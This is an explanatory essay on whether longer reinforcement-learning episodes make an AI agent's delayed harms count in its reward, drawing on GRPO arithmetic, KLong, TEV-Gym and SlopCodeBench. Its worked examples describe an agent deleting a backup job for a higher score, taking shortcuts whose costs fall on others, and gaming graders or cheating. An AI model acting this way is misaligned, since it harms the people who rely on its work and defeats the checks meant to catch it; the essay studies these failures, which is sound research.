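# Whether longer training episodes bring an AI agent's delayed harms within reach of its reward

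## What has to be true for a harm to count in training

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make whatever earned a high score more likely next time. AI companies use this method to turn language models, which produce text, into agents that run commands, edit files, browse websites or write to customers, receiving the result of each action before taking the next. Training tasks for agents have grown from single questions to work that takes hours or days. The simulated offices, shops and code repositories in which agents practise increasingly resemble real workplaces.

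Some of the harm an agent can do at work takes longer to appear than a training episode lasts, or falls on people whom the simulation leaves out. Longer and more lifelike training might make the score depend on such harm, so that agents learn to avoid it, or the score might still not reflect it. Which happens depends on how training turns a score into a change in behaviour.

### From an episode to an update

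Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the basic setting as a task, a set of actions open to the model, and a grader. The grader is usually automatic, such as a test program or a second language model that scores the attempt against a rubric. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes the usual loop for coding agents. The model proposes an action, the environment executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model stops or runs out of its budget of turns or text. Tests that the model has not seen then determine the reward, which is either the fraction passed or, more strictly, 1 for a fully correct result and 0 for anything else.

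An *episode* is one such attempt, from its start to the point after which nothing more affects its reward. A *rollout* is the recorded sequence of actions and observations. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, as the reward does here.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook on the subject, reduces the next step to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

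Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*. The term with ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. Ψ is a single number for how well things went. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely, a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and a Ψ of zero leaves the weights unchanged. The action's effects in the world change the model only through Ψ.

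For agents, Ψ now usually comes from a comparison. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, describe how agent training has largely abandoned the older practice of training a second model to predict rewards. The algorithm samples several rollouts of the same task instead and measures each against the rest. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) calls GRPO and its variants the dominant algorithms in the field. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the area, writes the quantity as a rollout's reward minus the average reward of its group:

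advantage of rollout *i* = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

Many implementations also divide by the spread of rewards in the group, which alters the size of the advantage and leaves its sign alone.

Take an agent whose task is to speed up a company's test suite, the collection of automatic checks that programmers run on their code. The suite runs overnight on a server that also copies the customer database to a second disk every night. The grader gives 0 if any test fails, and otherwise a score up to 1 that rises with the time saved. The algorithm samples four rollouts, with these made-up rewards:

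| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deleted the nightly backup job, which freed the disk | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| B | Ran the tests in parallel | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| C | Reused some slow setup work | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | Cut a corner and broke a test | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The average is 0.6. The update makes everything in rollout A more likely, including the deletion, and pushes twice as hard as it does for B. Rollout C did a decent job but changes nothing because its reward equals the average. Three weeks after such a deletion, the main disk fails, and the company's newest copy of the customer database is three weeks old. That loss far outweighs the benefit of a faster test suite, but the table doesn't include it.

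### Four conditions

The loss can lower A's advantage only if it occurs before grading. The episode took perhaps forty minutes, and the disk failed on day 21, long after the algorithm had used the reward. The deletion itself, however, is visible at once in the server's list of scheduled jobs, so a grader can penalize the act when the agent commits it (a *path penalty*) or penalize a forecast of what it will lead to. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a philosopher's report on whether training could produce AIs that feign good behaviour, treats sensitivity to a forecast as a separate case from sensitivity to consequences that have already happened. Penalizing a forecast lets a predicted harm affect the weights early, but the penalty is only as accurate as the forecast.

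The loss also has to fall on something the environment contains. Training normally runs in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the server with the code and the tests on it. The sandbox has no customers and no accountant who needs last month's orders, and its disks don't fail unless somebody has programmed them to. It could therefore run for three weeks without any harm appearing. When the agent later does the same thing on a real server, real people bear a loss that was absent from training, called an *off-environment cost*.

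Suppose the builders do simulate the failing disk, and the database vanishes before grading. The tests still pass because they use their own small set of sample data, so A still earns 1.0. Damage affects the reward only if the grader checks for it or it interferes with the task, as it would if the last test needed the customer database. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, points out that an agent may complete a task while taking unnecessary risks that standard success metrics do not penalise. Li and Shi argue that breaking rules often raises apparent success, because shortcuts are quick. In the table, A came top because of the deletion.

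Finally, the harm has to differ between the rollouts that the algorithm compares. Suppose the grader deducts a full point for a missing backup. If only A deleted the job, the rewards become 0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the average falls to 0.35, and A's advantage drops from +0.4 to −0.35, so the deletion becomes less likely. If all four rollouts deleted it, the rewards are 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −1.0 and the average is −0.4. The advantages are then +0.4, +0.2, 0 and −0.6, as in the table, and the update is the same as if the grader had not checked for the backup. A single rollout that kept the job would restore the signal, which is why Li and Shi treat the spread of rewards within a group as what drives learning.

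This last problem occurs in practice. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), which trains models to control robots, reports groups in which every rollout fails, so they yield no gradient when success is the only reward. It adds a bounded penalty for stalling, which gives failed rollouts that stalled a lower reward than those that kept acting.

Even when a harm meets all four conditions, the penalty for it falls on the whole rollout. Zhang points out that GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (fragment of text) the model produced in a rollout. Agent rollouts run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and a single wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as dozens of correct acts after it. Working out which act deserves the blame is the problem of *credit assignment*, and by Zhang's rough calculation the signal per action is about a hundred times noisier in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one.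 According to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), spreading a final reward over all steps can also reinforce redundant actions in successful rollouts, so the deletion could become more common even if it had saved no time.

### What a longer episode changes

Lengthening the episode directly affects one of these conditions, the timing. A month-long episode is still running when the disk fails on day 21. The extra time does not put customers into a sandbox, add a check to the grader, or make four rollouts behave differently.

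Longer episodes can help indirectly. Longer tasks tend to need larger environments, and a month of looking after a server is more likely to include a restore from backup than an evening spent on its tests. If the restore is part of the work, an agent that deleted the backup job fails the task, so the grader needs no special check. Longer rollouts also contain more decisions, so the four rollouts are more likely to diverge somewhere. But hard long tasks produce more groups in which every rollout fails, particularly early in training, and the blame for a failure in week three is spread over everything the agent did from the first day. My guess is that the restore matters most, because length helps when the later part of the task depends on what the earlier part left behind.

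### Three clocks

Discussions of "long" tasks can easily confuse three measures of time. One is *task horizon*, the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The standard figures come from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and they have been rising fast. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR times people on a set of tasks, fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time, and reports the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as how long an agent can act autonomously. METR (2026) also cautions that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work that people do requires collaboration. A long task horizon is therefore weak evidence about how an agent treats anyone else who depends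 on the server.

*Episode length* is how long one training attempt runs, in steps or in calendar time. Speeding up the test suite might take a programmer four hours and the agent forty minutes. An episode may also end before the work is finished. *QwenGyre* (2026), a system for training agents on very long tasks, has to handle attempts cut off by a deadline, where the reward reflects only part of the job.

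The *harm horizon* is the calendar time between an action and when its harm shows. For the backup, it is three weeks. An episode a hundred times as long as the agent's forty minutes would last just under three days. A *simulated clock* can close that gap by running through weeks of modelled time in hours of computing, if somebody has written the failing disk into the simulation.

### Where an episode really ends

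The period a company calls an episode may differ from the period that training acts on. Carlsmith uses *intuitive episode* for a natural-seeming unit with a reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. He uses *incentivized episode* for the period after an action that training "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". It can extend no further than the latest consequence that has causally influenced an update. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, and it may be far shorter.

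The two can differ when one episode affects the next. Carlsmith describes an agent that each day can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, with each day counting as an episode. On his account, simple policy-gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, teaches the agent to take the point. The update favours actions that did well within the day and gives no credit to whatever made the day a good one to start in. He offers this explanation tentatively, but the arithmetic of the group comparison supports it. Suppose the server carries over from task to task (a *persistent environment*) and a job on day 22 needs the missing backup. All four of that day's rollouts start on the same damaged server and lose the same amount, so the loss cancels out when each is compared with the group average. For training to penalize the deletion, a single episode has to span both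 jobs.

Training can sometimes favour behaviour whose benefits come only in later episodes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) tested for this in simple agents. As Carlsmith recounts, one algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes settled on cooperating almost 90% of the time, although it was set to ignore later episodes. A developer who trains many agents and keeps the one that does best at the end can have a similar effect, because this favours agents that sacrificed early reward for a better finish. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to shape agents much less than the training updates do, though this depends on the details.

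A model can also end up with goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. In Carlsmith's example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could acquire the goal of collecting them for all time, because both goals earn the same reward. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, base their behavioural selection model on a related principle, that we should expect an AI to have the cognitive patterns whose behaviour causes training to select those patterns. On that view, the lost database shapes the agent only if it changes which behaviour training selects. If it doesn't, training favours neither a careful agent nor a careless one.

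Longer episodes, especially in persistent environments, may bring the delayed consequences of an agent's actions within its reward. For example, when a restore fails before the reward is final, the agent learns to leave the backup alone. Alternatively, agents trained on longer episodes may go on to do work with longer consequences, so harms still fall on days and people that no episode covers. Training would then make the agents better at the task without penalizing the damage, or while rewarding it, as in rollout A.

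## Training on tasks that last hours: KLong and TEV-Gym

An agent that reproduces a machine-learning paper has to read it, write the code, run the experiments and fix whatever breaks. A full attempt can take more than twelve hours, and a poor choice in the first hour may cause no trouble until the tenth. If an episode covered the whole job, the reward could reflect that trouble. Two projects published in 2026 tried to train agents for such work, one by raising the time limit in stages and the other by rewarding progress along the way.

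### Raising the time limit in stages

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 106 billion parameters, mainly to reproduce papers. Their main test is PaperBench, where a judge model scores the agent's code against criteria that each paper's authors wrote. To get enough training tasks, they had one agent collect papers from three leading conferences and another write a scoring rubric for each. They blocked access to the official code and used an openly available model as the judge.

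The obvious method is end-to-end training, in which the agent attempts the whole task and the algorithm learns from the result. Liu and colleagues considered this infeasible because an attempt can take more than twelve hours and the algorithm has to compare several attempts at the same task. They also expected credit assignment to be unstable, since rewards on such tasks are rare and vary widely between attempts.

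Liu and colleagues began with imitation instead. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, produced thousands of long rollouts for KLong to copy. These contain far more text than a model can read at once, so the researchers cut each rollout into overlapping pieces. Every piece opens with the task description and the text of the paper, followed by one stretch of the rollout. Most of the increase in episode length came from this imitation training. The average PaperBench attempt grew from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9, while the average score rose from 38.6 to 55.9 out of 100.

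Reinforcement learning followed, in stages with time limits of two, four and six hours. When the limit arrives, the system stops the agent wherever it happens to be, and the judge scores the code. For each task the system runs *n* rollouts and cuts each into *K* pieces. Every piece receives a score Q from the judge. Its advantage A is Q minus the group average, as in GRPO, but the average here covers all *n* × *K* pieces. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

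Loss = −1/(n × K) · Σ min( r·A , clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) + β·KL

The sum covers every action in every piece. The ratio r is the probability the model now gives an action divided by the probability the previous version gave it. Raising r for an action with a positive A lowers the loss until r reaches 1+ε, where the clip removes any further gain. KL measures how far the model has moved from the previous version, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that change.

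Liu and colleagues give each piece its own Q but don't say whether the judge scores the code at the end of that piece or at the end of the rollout. If Q reflects only the piece, it won't penalize a decision in the first hour for problems that appear in the fifth. The judge probably scores the final code, because half-written code would do badly in a pool that includes finished work, and the update would then discourage early work merely for being early.

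KLong's average score on 20 PaperBench papers rose to 57.3 after the two-hour stage, 58.7 after the four-hour stage and 62.6 after the six-hour stage. The best open competitor scored 51.3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 69.8. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to longer time limits, which they think help the agent handle delayed rewards. But each stage also adds training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the longer limit from that of the extra training. Gains on other tasks were small. KLong fixed 314 of 500 software bugs and solved 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks, compared with 304 and 7 for the model trained only by imitation.

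### One reward for 20 actions or 2,000

Training penalizes every action in a failed rollout, so one fatal mistake makes 19 sound actions less likely in a rollout of 20 actions and 1,999 in a rollout of 2,000. Other rollouts correct this over time, because the sound actions also occur in successful ones, but the correction takes far more rollouts when each has more actions.

A simplified model gives a rough estimate of how many rollouts are needed. In it, each action either adds one point to the final reward or subtracts one, with equal chance, and the algorithm sees only the total. Rollouts with the good version of a given action score 2 points higher on average than rollouts with the bad version. The other actions add noise with a standard deviation of about √N, where N is the number of actions, so about 4.5 points for 20 actions and 45 for 2,000. The algorithm needs roughly 4N rollouts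 for the 2-point difference to reach twice its standard error. The times below assume KLong's pace after imitation, about 44 seconds a turn.

| | 20 actions | 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts needed | about 80 | about 8,000 |
| Time per rollout | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Total agent time | 19 hours | 22 years |

The compute needed for training rises steeply with episode length, which gives developers a reason to look for a signal before the episode ends. By a simple estimate, an episode with a hundred times as many actions requires a hundred times as many rollouts, each a hundred times as long. Real training needs much less compute than that, because one batch of rollouts carries information about every action and a language model generalises between similar actions.

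More rollouts may not settle the matter if the record omits something that affected the outcome. Zhang proves this with a small example, which can be restated as a server with a hidden setting that is equally likely to be on or off. Suppose the agent's choice always happens to match the setting, and every attempt succeeds. Because no attempt shows a mismatch, the record is equally consistent with one choice being better or worse than the other on average. A developer could find out by restoring the server to its state just before the choice, trying the alternative and running both versions to the end. If the effect appears five hours after the choice, each comparison takes another five hours.

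### Rewarding progress in TEV-Gym

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this waiting by building tasks with known correct answers. Its collection, TEV-Gym, has 1,170 environments in seven fields, including software engineering, security and quantum computing. In each, a program generates a complete and correct "latent world", such as a shop's customers, products and transactions. It writes this world out as files, then damages them in recorded ways, for instance by duplicating some records and deleting others. The agent receives the damaged files and has to produce a correct result, typically through about six stages of work.

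Because the program keeps the undamaged version, it can grade the agent's files after every turn. The grade, Φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum of checkpoints. A checkpoint can earn no more than its weakest prerequisite, so a correct summary built on a wrong table earns nothing. The reward for turn *t* is the change it made:

r_t = Φ(after turn t) − Φ(before turn t)

An agent that overwrites a correct table gets a negative reward on that turn. Φ starts at zero, so the changes add up to its final value, and the reward for the whole rollout is:

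R = (1 if the submitted work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final)

A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. The small extra term lets the algorithm compare rollouts when every one in a group fails. Hu and colleagues ran 192 rollouts on variants of one warehouse task, in 24 groups of eight. None passed, so an outcome reward would have produced no learning, but scores under Φ differed within every group.

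After training, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 5 of 18 expert-written computing and mathematics tasks at least once in five tries, up from 3 before. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also solved 5, and the claim that the small model matches them is based on this result. On single attempts, the small model succeeded 16% of the time, up from 12%, while both larger models succeeded 28% of the time. On computing tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which take an expert about eight hours each, its success rate rose from 4% to 10%, while Claude Opus 5 reached 52%.

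Those eight hours are the task horizon of the test, and the training episodes are far shorter. Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, took a median of 12.4 minutes on a TEV-Gym task, about six times the median for the slowest earlier training collection that Hu and colleagues timed. They also capped each training rollout at 64 tool calls.

### Whether rewards for progress shorten the reach

Rewarding each step might teach an agent to optimize only for the next step, in which case a longer episode would bring no more consequences into the reward. Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm assigns step rewards to actions.

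Hu and colleagues credit each turn with all the reward that comes after it, called the return-to-go, and compare this with the group's average at the same turn number. Suppose a rushed fix at turn 5 lifts Φ from 0.2 to 0.4 but leaves a mess, and the rollout fails with Φ at 0.3. Turn 5's return-to-go is 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 0.025. In another rollout, a careful turn 5 leaves Φ at 0.2, and the job later passes with Φ at 1. That turn's return-to-go is 1 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 1.2. The careful action scores far higher, although it showed no progress at the time, because the return-to-go still counts reward through the end of the episode.

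The result reverses if the algorithm credits each turn only with the state of the work right after it. The rushed fix then earns more than the careful action, 0.4 against 0.2 before any weighting. Hu and colleagues tested this variant on a smaller model. Its average score equalled that of the full method, but it solved 1 of the 18 tasks in five tries, where the full method solved 2, and more of its rollouts ran out of room before submitting. One task is too small a difference to rely on. The unfinished rollouts are more informative, because an agent would behave this way if staying in a good state earned as much reward as finishing.

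Many algorithms compromise by discounting later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a loss that arrives 1,000 actions later keeps about 0.00004 of its weight. Shortening the reach also reduces the noise in the simplified model above. If each action's point arrived immediately, return-to-go would remove the noise from earlier actions, which is about half of the total on average. Removing the rest would require ignoring the future entirely, including every delayed harm. A short reach has one safety advantage, because optimising over a longer stretch can also reward longer harmful plans.

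KLong's reach is limited instead by how much of a task each training stage covers. In the two-hour stage, a design that would have made the experiments fail at hour eight can lower the reward only through its effect on the code at hour two. Even the last stage covers only half of a twelve-hour task.

### The case for rewarding only the outcome

Rewards for progress depend on somebody's definition of progress. According to *Explore More, Drift Less*, such substitutes carry their own errors and may reward partial progress that still steers the agent wrong. Its remedy is to reward only full success and run more attempts at each task. With success rate p and n independent attempts, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure, and so yields a signal, is:

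1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a task 5% of the time, its chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way topped the public leaderboard of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, in February 2026. Leaderboard entries use different base models and software, so the ranking is weak evidence for the training method. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same principles gained 16.6 points on a standard test of bug fixing.

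The protocol in *Explore More, Drift Less* also pools the actions from all rollouts, so that each action counts equally. Some implementations instead average the loss within each rollout first, which gives each action in a long rollout less weight. Long rollouts are often those in which the agent made an early mistake and recovered.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* partly supports the outcome-only view. The study trained three small models on trip planning and changed only the reward. Rewarding success alone was never best, but it trailed the best reward by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The most detailed reward gave the largest model its highest planning score, 62.8%, but lowered its average on unrelated question answering from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7%. Supporters of outcome rewards could add that the study used groups of only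 eight.

The argument weakens as tasks get longer, because running enough attempts takes much more agent time. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved about 3% of TEV-Gym tasks. At that rate, the formula gives 53 attempts for an 80% chance of a mixed group, and at 1% it gives about 160. Under KLong's six-hour limit, 53 attempts could take up to 318 hours of agent time for one task in one update. If the success rate is zero, no number of attempts is enough. Hu and colleagues also trained their smaller model on outcomes alone, with 24 attempts per task, and replaced any group that wasn't mixed. The model scored no better on average than before training, and each step used almost twice as much computing time as their own method.

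Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* and found that most of the field is moving towards step-by-step signals, because a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks lengthen. They warn that developers may train and evaluate agents using the same assumptions about what counts as progress, so mistakes in those assumptions would go unnoticed. *LexiHorizon* (2026) takes an intermediate approach to training agents that search for information. It adds a limited bonus for tool calls, but only when the final answer has earned some reward.

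On current evidence, outcome rewards can suffice for tasks of a few dozen turns that the model sometimes solves. None of these studies shows that they work for tasks lasting several hours, where the case for rewarding progress is stronger. Φ largely avoids the objection about faulty substitutes because it compares the work with a known answer, though real jobs seldom have one. Hu and colleagues also tested 14 ways of gaming Φ, and all scored zero.

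### Which costs the agent bears

In both projects, an agent's early mistakes lower its reward if they damage the graded work before time runs out. If KLong misreads the paper in the first hour, the judge finds the wrong method in the code. If the TEV agent loads a faulty table, its scores stay low on the later checkpoints that depend on that table.

Wasted time affects the reward indirectly. If KLong wastes time, it has less code to show when it reaches the limit. In TEV-Gym, slowness has no effect until the agent exhausts its allowance, and then the agent loses the full point for passing. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model exhausted its allowance in 52% of rollouts. The bonus in *LexiHorizon* instead rewards successful agents for making more calls.

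Harms to anyone else remain outside the reward. KLong's rollouts run in sandboxes that the system destroys after use, so no later user inherits the code. In TEV-Gym, two rollouts that end with the same files earn the same reward regardless of the steps taken, so an unchecked act such as the backup deletion would not lower the reward without a path penalty.

One of the TEV environments resembles work where such harm arises. The agent reviews 430 cloud resources and writes a report on how to cut the bill. Under the rules, it should recommend a smaller database server when processor use stays under 25% for 95% of the time and there are few connections. The remaining 5% of a month is about 36 hours, so a server that runs a heavy payroll job one day a month could meet the rule. If the company then moved to a smaller server, it would discover the problem on payday. The grader compares the agent's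 recommendations and savings with the reference answer, so the agent gets the highest reward by recommending the smaller server. A longer episode would not reveal the problem, because the environment contains a table of past usage and doesn't run the payroll job.

Hu and colleagues also left out some kinds of task from the start, including those that involve live services and open-ended requests to improve something, because they needed answers that a program could determine in advance. This requirement makes progress easy to measure, but it also excludes many delayed harms, since a mistake in a live service can hurt its users later.

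### Episode lengths at the largest laboratories

Companies with more computing power can probably run longer episodes than these. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he did not expect reinforcement learning over year-long rollouts, and suggested "a week or a month at most". The interview was recorded on 4 December 2025 and published in June 2026. Shah said his opinions were his own, not Google's. He was also guessing what companies would do, not reporting how long any company's episodes run.

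He used the estimate to argue that catastrophic misalignment is not the default outcome. An agent trained over a week should learn to get a high score by the end of the week, by cheating if necessary, which is very different from planning to take over the world. He accepted that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones.

By the same estimate, training can cover only some harms. If a disk fails 21 days after the agent deletes the backup job, a one-month episode could include the failure, but a one-week episode would not. Learning from month-long episodes in real time would be slow. Although a company can run thousands at once, the first update that reflects a month of consequences would come a month after the actions, and without overlapping runs there would be about twelve such updates a year. Simulating time or giving rewards before the episode ends would speed this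 up, but an early reward reflects only what has gone wrong by then.

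## Codebases the agent must keep working in: SlopCodeBench

When an agent adds a feature to a program, the next task usually starts from the code it left behind. If one episode covered both tasks, the second would test the code written for the first. Software maintenance therefore gives longer episodes their best chance of making an agent's mistakes lower its own reward. That chance depends on how much poor code hurts later tasks. Several groups measured this in 2026 with benchmarks, which evaluate finished models and do not train them.

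### Extending the same program again and again

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent starts each problem with a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but has no memory of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design. It never sees the tests.

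In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version has a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

Orlanski and colleagues score success in three ways. *Strict* success requires passing every test, including those from all earlier checkpoints. *Isolated* success leaves out the earlier tests, and *core* success covers only behaviour that the specification states or shows. They also measure the code itself, in two ways that have no effect on the success scores. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex:

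mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. Suppose a program has one function with CC 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with CC 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 0.5. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, which grows to CC 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.64.

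### Whether later tasks suffered

None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT 5.5, achieved strict success at 14.8% of checkpoints and isolated success at 28.1%. Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. In one of these attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly by writing nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python repositories.

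Core success also fell as the problems progressed, from 64.6% to 35.5%, while the cost of a checkpoint grew 2.2 times. The eroded code may not be the cause, since later checkpoints may be harder and an agent that crashes scores zero on every remaining checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint, and a correlation of 0.167 between erosion and the next checkpoint's cost. Code length correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502.

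*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested the link by experiment. After each change, the agent received a short report listing overly complex functions and untested lines. On 35 SlopCodeBench problems, these reports removed nearly all the erosion that remained when agents got only a general reminder. GPT-6 Luna's erosion score fell from 0.70 to below 0.01. Across four models, the share of hidden tests passed at the last checkpoint changed by −1.7 percentage points (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). Much of the improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones, although three of the four models also reduced total branching by 14% to 21%.

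Chapados and colleagues suspect that many failures come from misread specifications, which tidier code can't fix, and that complexity starts to matter in codebases orders of magnitude larger. Nobody has tested the second idea. If it is right, the harm from tangled code would appear long after an eight-checkpoint episode ended.

Avoiding erosion may also reduce success in the short run. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid sloppy patterns, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict success fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. That gap is only about eleven checkpoints, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily. Still, an outcome reward summed over all the checkpoints would have been higher without the instruction.

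### The same task from two starting points

A fairer test gives the agent the same later task twice, once on its own code and once on somebody else's. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 real Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes once starting from the developers' code at that point and once starting from its own. They ran five coding systems on two models.

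On average, agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers'. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. In one case, the code an agent wrote for its first change split a file into lines incorrectly. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but failed when it started from its own because it reused the faulty logic.

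Pan and colleagues then separated the later tasks by whether the agent's own code still passed the tests from earlier changes:

| Agent's own starting code | Later tasks | Everything passes, from developers' code | Everything passes, from own code | Gap on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
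| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

"Everything passes" means that the agent solved the new task and all earlier tests passed. Almost all of the damage comes from tests the agent had already broken or never passed. When its code passed them, the agent did about as well as it did on the developers' code. The changes were small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, and three in a row is a short sequence.

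In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that agents usually did worse when building on agent-written code than on human code, even though the agent-written code passed the existing tests. They deleted function bodies in real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed. An agent then tackled the project's next issue, on either the rewritten code or the human original. It did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points, though each combination had only one run per task. The best predictors were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. Standard measures such as cyclomatic complexity mostly had no explanatory power.

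The two results differ, which may be due to the design of the experiments. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the next issue concerns the functions that the agent has just rewritten, so a small difference the tests missed is more likely to matter. In both studies, the usual style measures were poor predictors of later success. An agent trained on its own later tasks would have a reason to keep old behaviour working, but much less reason to write code that a reviewer would call clean.

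### When a shortcut stops paying

Suppose an agent takes a shortcut that saves 10 minutes now. Each later task has a probability of 0.3 of running into it, and when that happens the agent loses 15 minutes. The expected loss per later task is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 minutes, so after *k* later tasks the shortcut has gained the agent 10 − 4.5*k* minutes:

| Later tasks in the episode | Expected gain from the shortcut |
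|---|---|
| 0 | +10 minutes |
| 1 | +5.5 |
| 2 | +1 |
| 3 | −3.5 |
| 4 | −8 |

If the reward falls with time spent, an episode needs at least three later tasks before the shortcut lowers the reward on average. A SlopCodeBench problem with four checkpoints would be long enough. The signal is noisy, though, because there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none of the three later tasks runs into the shortcut, in which case the rollout finishes 10 minutes ahead.

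Failed tasks seem to hurt the agent more than extra token use does. When Pan and colleagues' agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code. The penalty for failure depends on the grader. In the first row of their table, the gap between the two starting points is 7.6 points if only the new task counts and 21.9 if all the earlier tests count too. A grader that reran the old tests would therefore penalize the agent about three times as much for starting from broken code. Part of the difference is automatic, since an unrepaired failure counts against every later task, but that also gives the agent a reason to repair it.

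If another team does the later work, it has 20 tasks a month that might run into the shortcut, and it loses an expected 90 minutes a month. The agent's total doesn't include that loss, so it stays at +10 minutes however many months the episode covers, and training would make the shortcut more common. If the agent does every third task and the other team does the rest, the episode has to cover nine later tasks for the agent to do three of them.

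The benchmarks have a similar gap, because the code is always handed to another run of an agent. Patel and colleagues did not study people working on agent-written code because that would have required recruiting many developers.

### Whether anyone trains this way

No published training run seems to have carried one repository through several different tasks in a single episode and counted the later tasks towards the reward. Such an episode would be short enough to run. GPT 5.5 averaged six minutes per checkpoint on SlopCodeBench, so eight checkpoints would take about 48 minutes, well inside KLong's six-hour limit. The checkpoints would have to share one episode because a loss inherited from an earlier episode cancels out within the group. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which describes practical experience with rewards for coding agents, lists credit assignment over the building of a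 whole repository as an open problem.

Some training comes close to this. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), files persist for a whole episode but the agent's working context does not, so the agent has to write down what it will need, and a poor note can hurt it later. The shopping environment chains six purchases that depend on one another, but each coding episode is a single repair. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), a follow-up that uses distillation (training on a teacher model's outputs), keeps the persistent files. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) does not reset the repository between failed attempts, but every attempt addresses the same issue.

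*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) goes further in one respect. It trains agents on phones whose files and settings can carry over into the next episode, because a full reset takes several minutes. But the carry-over is between episodes, so the reward still doesn't penalize an agent for the damage it leaves behind. The developers fully reset the phones from time to time so that leftover changes don't make tasks trivial.

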